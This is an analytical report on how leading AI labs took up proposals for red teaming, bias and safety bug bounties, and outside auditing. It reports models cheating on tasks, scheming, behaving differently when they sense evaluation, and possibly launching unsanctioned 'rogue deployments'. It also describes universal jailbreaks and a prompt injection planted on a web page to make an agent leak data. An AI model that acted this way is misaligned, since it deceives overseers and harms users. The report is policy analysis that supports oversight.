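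The red teamers found that models could sometimes give accurate, detailed, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic expected larger models, and models with access to tools, to be more capable. It warned that without safeguards these risks could become real within two or three years. The company used the results to develop repeatable tests and safeguards.

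The exercise tested the model in more depth than a general search for offensive answers would, because one alarming reply does not show that a model can guide someone through a long and difficult process. But 150 hours over six months is only about six hours a week. The Forum's account describes what worried Anthropic but does not give the number of experts, so readers cannot judge how much of the subject they covered.

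DeepMind tried to automate much of the work. In 2022 its researchers used one language model to test another, a conversational version of DeepMind's Gopher. The testing model wrote questions likely to provoke a harmful reply, Gopher answered them, and a scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The researchers looked for offensive language, leaks of training data, invented or misplaced contact details, and bias against particular groups. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the machine-written questions provoked offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written for earlier research.

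This method can run far more tests than a few dozen people could, and it depends less on each tester's inventiveness. However, it misses any harm that the scoring model fails to recognise. The Gopher study is good evidence that DeepMind developed a method of red teaming, but it does not show how thoroughly Google tested the products it later sold. The study was a research exercise, and the Forum's account mentions no release decision that depended on it.

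### Sharing methods and data

All three labs published methods that other developers could use. DeepMind described its automated approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* the same year and went further by releasing its dataset of attacks, which other researchers could then study.

In November 2024 OpenAI released two papers, which it announced in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. One covers automated red teaming with reinforcement learning, a method of training a model through rewards. The other, by Ahmad and colleagues, is a guide to working with outside testers. OpenAI had also published Evals, a collection of software and templates for testing models, when it launched GPT-4. Anyone could contribute tests.

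The guide discusses which version of a model to give testers. A version without safeguards can reveal the underlying dangers early, but it may be hard to use and may not represent the finished product. Experts testing GPT-4, for example, struggled to get the base model to produce the behaviour they were looking for. Testing after release shows most accurately how well the safeguards work, but by then the public is already exposed. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the purpose of the test. A company's statement that outsiders tested a model is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the version.

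Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Outside red teaming is expensive, and reading harmful material can hurt the people who do it. Testers may gain a business or research advantage from seeing a model early. Publishing a weakness may help criminals before the developer has fixed it, a problem the 2018 report raised but did not solve. As models become more capable, testers will also need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. The paper concluded that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

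There is some evidence that labs used what their competitors shared. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card mentioned the method of testing models with models, and Ahmad and colleagues cited both the DeepMind and the Anthropic studies. Microsoft shared a practical lesson through the Frontier Model Forum. More than 20 of its specialists had tested GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards, and more than 50 later tested Bing chat, the product Microsoft built on it. The later group found new risks even though it started with a list from the earlier work, so a company that builds on another developer's model cannot rely on that developer's tests alone.

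### A profession across companies

OpenAI used to select testers separately before each major release. In 2023 it set up a standing group, the Red Teaming Network, and accepted applications until 1 December that year. It offered to pay members for each project and said some might work as little as five hours a year (OpenAI, 2023). It looked for people from many countries and fields, including chemistry and child safety, and did not require experience with AI.

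Members could discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with one another, much like the community that the 2020 report described. But OpenAI chose the members and decided which of them would test each model. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some of their work could remain confidential indefinitely. This arrangement protected OpenAI's trade secrets but denied other companies much of the benefit. If a member found a weakness in an OpenAI model that probably affected Google's models too, the rules might prevent them from warning Google.

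The Frontier Model Forum brings several companies together, but its 2023 paper mainly collects each member's description of its own red teaming exercise. In it, Anthropic wrote that red teaming was "presently more art than science" and that it wanted to standardise the process so that people could compare models meaningfully. Anthropic was also setting up a process for labs to report national security risks to one another and to other relevant parties. These were steps towards the 2020 proposal, but the joint paper did not create a shared team.

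A public event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023 came closer to testing across companies. Visitors tried to find flaws in models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same people could test competing models under common rules, without an invitation from a lab. However, outside groups organised the event, the companies supplied the models, and it lasted only a few days. Short public sessions can attract a much wider range of testers than a lab would hire, but they are less suitable for problems that require weeks of expert work or access to a model before release.

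### One name for several practices

AI companies used the term "red teaming" for the 23 researchers' examination of DALL-E 2, the biosecurity experts' work at Anthropic and the use of a language model to generate questions for Gopher. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2023 that there was a "lack of clarity" about what the term meant in AI. OpenAI had already written in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card that it was working towards clearer terminology, partly to avoid giving false assurances, but would keep using "red team" for simplicity.

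The definition of red teaming has also become looser. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card used the 2020 report's wording, which describes dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards agency, instead used the Frontier Model Forum's wording, which describes a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities. The newer definition doesn't require anyone to think like an attacker, so almost any organised safety test could qualify.

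There are good reasons to use the term "red teaming" broadly. GPT-4o's voice imitation occurred without any attack, so a team that only posed as criminals might have missed it. Testers with different backgrounds also notice different things, so a single standard procedure could produce the uniformity that the 2020 report warned against.

Red teaming becomes a problem when a company offers it as proof that a model is safe. The statement "We red teamed this model" is hardly verifiable, because a few hours of casual questioning would make it true. An outsider has something to check if the company says that 65 people tested the final candidates through the same app customers use, and that one named fault remained. But the outsider usually has only the developer's word for it, unless an independent evaluator also had access.

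### Verdicts on red teaming

**By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had done what the 2020 report asked.** Each ran red-teaming exercises and published methods that others could use. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which also published the number of testers, the versions they used and some of the faults that remained. Anthropic shared data as well as methods. The evidence for Google is the weakest of the three and comes mainly from DeepMind's research. The recommendation set no minimum number of hours or testers, so the dispute over OpenAI's testing time does not change the verdict on OpenAI.

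The professional community was a suggestion in the discussion, not part of the recommendation, and the labs built only part of it. OpenAI brought specialists together in a network it controlled, and companies could compare their practices through the Frontier Model Forum.

**The verdict on the 2018 report's call for extensive red teaming is "cannot be told".** The labs have published examples of problems they found and fixed, but not a full list of what their testers reported, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the problems the labs fixed before release.

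## Bounties for reporting bias and safety problems

A bounty can bring in people the lab has never heard of, whereas a lab chooses the red teamers it recruits to examine its model. In their 2018 appendix, Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI vendors should offer bounties, and whether governments, non-profits or philanthropists could pay where a vendor would not or could not, for example when the software is a free academic project.

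The 2020 recommendation extended bounties from security exploits to bias and safety problems. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, outsiders had too little incentive to look for these problems and no formal way to report them, so journalists and civil society groups had uncovered many of the known cases. The report suggested that users might go to the company first if it listened and paid. It predicted that bounties would increase scrutiny but not prove a system safe, because few people might take part and some faults are hard to find however large the bounty. It also suggested that bias and safety might need different treatment, and companies have handled them very differently.

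### Twitter's contest for bias

Twitter, which had no author on either report, ran what it billed as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The site had cropped photos using software that predicted which part of a picture people would want to see first. In October 2020, users had complained that it seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Twitter tested the model, confirmed that it did not treat everyone fairly, and began showing standard photos uncropped in May 2021, according to the company's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

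Twitter then invited the public to look for other harms. Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, could enter between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter 2021). Entrants received the model and the cropping code and had to build their own assessment, using both numbers and qualitative argument. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three places, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries.

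Bogdan Kulynych won first prize by showing that beauty filters could change how the model scored a face. The Next Web (2021) reported that his work suggested the software amplified social expectations of beauty. Other winners found that the software tended to crop out older and disabled people and favoured Latin script over Arabic. The original complaint had been about race, so the contest served its purpose by finding problems that nobody had raised with the company.

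AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. The algorithms that arrange timelines or match users to advertisements would have been a much more serious test. The five winners shared $7,000, and the other participants were paid nothing. Twitter had also begun to abandon automatic cropping before the contest, so it could admit the faults without giving up a feature it still wanted.

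Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethical AI team, organised the contest with her colleague Jutta Williams, according to Tech Brew (2021). In November 2022, fifteen months after the one-week pilot ended, Twitter dismissed the entire team in its mass layoffs, VentureBeat reported. Gizmodo (2022) found about half a dozen members announcing their layoffs on Twitter. The company had lost the people best placed to turn the pilot into a regular programme.

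### Bias bounties after Twitter

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns against harm from AI, published a study by Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues called *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* The study drew on experience in computer security and covered how harms are discovered and disclosed, and redress for the people affected. Twitter's contest dealt with discovery and disclosure. Redress, which hardly matters for a badly cropped photo, would be very important if the biased system screened patients or job applicants.

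Other organisations adopted the idea. The US Department of Defense opened a public bias bounty for language models in January 2024, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury co-founded, began running its own contests. These closely resemble the third-party bounties raised as a question in the 2018 appendix.

OpenAI tried something similar when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Users could enter a feedback contest and win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's API. The company was particularly interested in harmful answers that people might encounter in ordinary use. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI cited the League's study, the 2020 report and Twitter's contest as partial inspiration. Biased answers could presumably have won, but the contest was not specifically about bias. API credits are also of little use to someone who doesn't write software.

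The bounties that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later set up were for security, misuse and dangerous knowledge. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group probably could not have claimed a bounty from any of them.

### From security flaws to safety flaws

OpenAI opened a bounty for security flaws in April 2023 but excluded safety problems with its models. Most of the safety bounties that followed were for "universal jailbreaks". A jailbreak gets a model to answer a question it should refuse, and a universal one works across a wide range of questions.

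| Opened | Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI, security | Flaws in software and accounts | $20,000 at launch | Anyone |
| August 2024 | Anthropic, unreleased safeguards | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields, including weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 | Selected applicants |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, public demonstration | Getting past eight levels of safeguards | $20,000 | Anyone |
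| May 2025 | Anthropic, updated safeguards | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Selected applicants |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | One prompt that unlocks ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | Selected applicants |
| October 2025 | Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other misuse | $7,500 | Public programme |
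| July 2026 | OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Selected applicants |

In August 2024, more than four years after the recommendation, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* stated that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. This was slightly too strong, since Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* said the company had already been paying invited researchers for finding safety problems in its public models. Anthropic also linked the new programme to its voluntary commitments through the White House and the G7.

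The August 2024 programme tested a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained to block dangerous requests and answers. Participants received ten forbidden questions and had to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

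In February 2025 Anthropic put a later version of the classifiers online for about a week and let anyone try to get past them. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. The results show that the failure of 183 selected people to break a safeguard is weak evidence that it can't be broken. They don't prove that open entry works better, because Anthropic had changed the system between the two rounds.

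In May 2025, Anthropic went back to selecting applicants for its next bounty programme, and on 22 May it moved the participants to another programme to test the classifiers on its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent programme, in place by March 2026, with a top reward of $35,000.

OpenAI ran its first biology bounties in 2025, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a second prize of $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. The following spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty permanent but kept it private, and doubled the top reward.

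Google has paid people to report flaws in its generative AI products since October 2023. It excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as finding an answer that is freely available online (Google, 2023). According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to change something. Google paid over $50,000 for the reports.

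*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google's bounties for AI-related issues had passed $430,000 in total by October 2025. Much of that money probably came from an invitation-only hacking session in Tokyo that April. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over $400,000 in rewards for the session, where participants filed more than 70 reports.

Google then started a separate bounty programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the programme pays for attacks such as those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, but not for jailbreaks or "alignment issues". Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise a reward to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

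In March 2026, OpenAI opened a broader programme, a public Safety Bug Bounty that it said would accept problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the scope concerns agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might plant text on a website that makes someone's agent leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also pays for reports of ways to evade account bans and of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the models' reasoning, though the latter protects the company's secrets and has little to do with public safety.

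OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for reports of abuse and safety risks, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which is low compared with what it pays for security flaws. In November 2026 it raised its security rewards to as much as $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. An exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The gap may make commercial sense, since criminals will also pay for a way into a company's servers. But it gives people who could look for either kind of problem a clear financial reason to choose security.

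### Two programmes against the 2020 list

The 2020 report listed six issues that a bounty organiser should address. Twitter's bias contest and Anthropic's permanent safety programme are useful to compare because both companies published detailed rules.

| Design issue | Twitter, 2021 | Anthropic, rules of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay according to severity | **Partly.** Fixed prizes, mostly by rank | **Yes.** A sliding scale up to $35,000, by how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are |
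| Soliciting and judging entries | **Yes.** Open entry and a published task | **Partly.** Entry by application; an internal grading scheme applied at Anthropic's "sole" discretion |
| Prompt disclosure | **Yes.** Winners announced within days, lessons published later | **No.** Participants need permission to disclose even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed |
| A way to report faults in deployed systems | **Partly.** HackerOne, for one week | **Yes.** HackerOne at any time for participants |
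| Handling reports and fixing faults | **Partly.** Twitter was already phasing out cropping | **Partly.** Anthropic can retrain its classifiers, but participants get no deadline for a fix |
| Avoiding perverse incentives | **Partly.** A prize for general methods, but no pay for most entrants | **Partly.** No pay for trivial jailbreaks, but more money for more dangerous detail |

Twitter's bounty program was more open, while Anthropic's paid better and was more permanent. The difference in openness is partly due to the subject, since publishing a finding about cropped photos is harmless but publishing a working method for extracting information about biological weapons is dangerous. But Anthropic's secrecy goes further than that danger requires. It also covers the identity of other participants and has no time limit, so it applies even to flaws that no longer exist.

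### Why the labs exclude most model faults

OpenAI left model safety problems out of its 2023 bounty, explaining that they are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly. Google later made this argument in more detail. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so it is hard to say how much harm it does. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, but two jailbreaks that look different can exploit the same weakness. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks.

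Google's staff may not be able to reproduce a fault even from a clear report with a video, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If they can't, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they are testing it incorrectly, or the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts.

These are real difficulties, and both reports anticipated some of them. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 what the equivalent of "patching" would be for AI. Labs can reasonably keep model faults out of a security programme because they lack a quick fix, but that hardly justifies paying nothing for them anywhere, since the 2020 report allowed for payment even when no fix is ready.

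Anthropic's programme also shows that a lab can get around several of Google's objections. Using a fixed set of questions makes jailbreaks comparable, and requiring one method to work on every question filters out minor tricks. Anthropic said it could generate artificial examples similar to the jailbreaks it discovered and train a new classifier on them, so one report can help block many related attacks without a separate fix for each.

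This solution requires a very narrow bounty. It works for biological weapons because Anthropic can write down in advance what the model must never explain. Bias rarely shows up in a single answer, so a person usually has to compare many answers to detect it. Twitter dealt with this by asking entrants for an assessment and the code behind it. A lab could ask for the same for a language model, although judging the entries would take much more work than checking ten answers.

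Google asks people to report harmful content through the feedback function in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explained that this records the context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a sensible reason to prefer the feedback function, but Google could record the same information and still pay for the best reports. In its first-year review, Google said it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, including how to classify them and spot duplicates, but its new bounty a year later still excluded jailbreaks.

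Companies outside the large labs pay for some of the work that those labs exclude. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for people who develop ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. An outside contest can compare several developers under the same rules, but its organizers cannot require them to fix what contestants find.

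### Selected entrants and confidential findings

Anthropic said it restricted entry to respond to submissions quickly, and in 2024 it planned to widen access later. The public demonstration in February 2025 was a step in that direction, but the permanent programme still takes only accepted applicants. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that applicants also need relevant experience. The 2020 report called for "broad-based scrutiny", but favouring experienced jailbreakers brings in skilled people who may all think about the problem in similar ways.

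OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their biology programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google sums up its policy on the bugs it pays for as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks researchers for reasonable notice before publication so that it can fix the fault, but does not try to control what they then disclose.

Secrecy matters here because the 2020 report proposed bounties to help outsiders verify what companies claim. If participants cannot talk, the public learns only what the company chooses to release. Anthropic released a fair amount about its first classifier test, including the number of participants and hours, but readers had to trust the company's account of the result. As with OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, confidentiality can also keep participants from warning other companies about a shared flaw.

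Researchers outside these programmes may lose their accounts or face legal threats, because testing whether a model will produce something harmful can violate the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith. They also wanted these researchers to be protected against account suspension.

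The labs have adopted parts of the safe-harbour proposal. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which Google says allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives bounty participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorised testing. But this permission covers only people Anthropic has accepted, and the proposal was largely meant for researchers without a company's approval.

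Longpre and a larger group followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about what should happen after someone finds a flaw. They recommended standard report forms, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer that might be affected. This system would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since the same method often works on several models.

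Adoption has been patchy here too. Anthropic accepts safety reports from anyone by email and wants to hear about universal jailbreaks circulating on public forums. OpenAI's 2026 programme gives researchers a public channel for problems that its security bounty would not have covered. These channels are useful for reaching one company at a time, but they do not pass reports on to its competitors, and the confidentiality terms make it harder for the person who found the flaw to do so.

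### Verdicts on bounties

**OpenAI and Anthropic had each partly carried out the 2020 recommendation by the end of 2025.** Anthropic has the stronger case because its February 2025 demonstration was open to anyone, paid cash and had clear rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT contest was public but paid only in credits, and its biology bounties accepted only selected applicants. Neither company piloted a bounty dedicated to bias. OpenAI's public safety programme came after the cut-off and does not cover bias either, so it would not have changed the verdict on OpenAI.

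**The verdict on Google is "not done".** Google ran a public bounty for AI-specific exploits, the subject of a question in the 2018 appendix, but explicitly declined to pay for reports about the safety of what its models say. The verdict is close because Google does pay for reports of attackers using its AI to tamper with someone's account, and OpenAI counted similar attacks on agents as safety problems in 2026. Under OpenAI's classification, the verdict would be "done in part".

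## Third-party auditing

Bounty hunters and red teamers look for faults in a system that a company lets them use, but they usually cannot check the company's claims about itself, such as a claim that it had good reasons to consider a model safe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed third-party auditing to check such claims. AI developers have good reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and dangerous technical details private, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor could examine the private material securely and tell the public whether the company's claims were accurate.

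The recommendation was only that a coalition set up a task force on how to conduct and fund such audits. Developers, civil society groups and policymakers could use the task force to work out which applications to audit first, how to handle intellectual property, and how much to standardise audits of a changing technology.

### The missing task force

As of the end of 2025, no coalition appears to have created the task force that the 2020 report recommended to work out who should audit AI companies and who should pay. The closest match was a consortium that the US government launched in February 2024, with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It had the broad membership the report wanted, but its job was instead to help write guidelines for testing and managing AI systems.

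Evaluators have also begun to organise. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under. The standard helps readers compare evaluations but does not settle how to pay for audits.

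In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI companies. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) came out almost six years after the recommendation. It covers much of what the task force was supposed to study, including secure access to private information, lessons from other industries and the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit.

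### Evaluating a model and auditing a claim

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave, whereas an audit examines the developer. Suppose a company announces that its newest model needs no extra safeguards because the model can't do much AI research by itself. An evaluator would give the model research tasks. An auditor would also ask whether the company ran its own tests properly, reported all the results and followed its own rules about safeguards. The model could perform as expected in the evaluation even if the company had broken those rules.

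An auditor needs something definite to check, and Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks this is often missing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report results on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the model to pass them. Cotra worried that talk of "auditing" was premature.

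This is a serious problem for broad claims, such as the claim that a model poses little risk, but much less so for narrow ones. An auditor could already check whether a company gave its testers the final version of a model, or whether it delayed a release when its own policy required it. For broader claims, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested borrowing a method from safety-critical industries, where the developer sets out the arguments and evidence for each claim. An auditor can then show which step of an argument fails, even if nobody can prove the whole claim.

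### What outside evaluators received

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It studies what AI systems can do without human help. OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to OpenAI's system card, the team did not test the final version and could not train the model further for its tasks. In preliminary tests, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

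METR got more information about GPT-5 in 2025. It used AI to review the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating but also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. METR was relying partly on OpenAI's word, whereas an auditor would try to check the answers.

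METR does not accept payment for these evaluations, though companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access, which it can't buy elsewhere.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. With OpenAI, it tested training methods meant to prevent scheming and showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is a problem for every evaluator, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo did this research jointly with OpenAI and was not auditing the company.

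The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the US testers got past its safeguards in most of the cases they tried. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't need the labs' money. But the labs gave them access voluntarily, and the institutes evaluated models without checking whether the companies had kept their promises.

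One engagement before the end of 2025 came closer to an audit. That October, METR, an outside organisation, published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

In May 2026 METR published a report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Outsiders could not have learned this from testing public products, since companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can.

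### METR's checks on Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on automated research and development, meaning the use of AI to build more capable AI. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

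The same review shows how hard it is for the public to follow such a dispute. Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not address whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the same section of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could not have reached the second finding by testing the models alone, because that finding depends on what Anthropic had said it would treat as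 a warning.

METR also published a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

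The main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR thought Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, or that its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

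Anthropic could not change the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up their own development. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

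Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of the speedup from competitors, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, although readers still can't verify that judgment themselves.

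### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. He also committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

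Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The Indian Express carried the story in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* and added that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

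On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

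OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. The other three are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The agreements differ considerably from Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
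|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints relevant to four questions | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and transcripts |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods; only authorised employees | OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more |
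| Publication | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has made substantial progress towards keeping its pledge, but for only one evaluator so far. According to McCandlish, METR's November findings came from separate work that had begun earlier, so they are not a result of the pledge.

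OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, and an evaluator about to start work has little reason to exaggerate the restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

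The interview rules also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI's announcement referred instead to its commitments under the White House accord, a much weaker document.

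In one respect, though, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is closer to an audit than most earlier work. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control and that models have not attempted this during internal use. Both claims are falsifiable, so they fit the 2020 definition of a verifiable claim. They also partly address Cotra's objection, provided Apollo gets enough evidence to test them.

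### Can a lab choose an independent auditor?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators can see and can decline to invite them back. Critics argue that this makes real independence impossible. Rumman Chowdhury, who organised Twitter's bias contest, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

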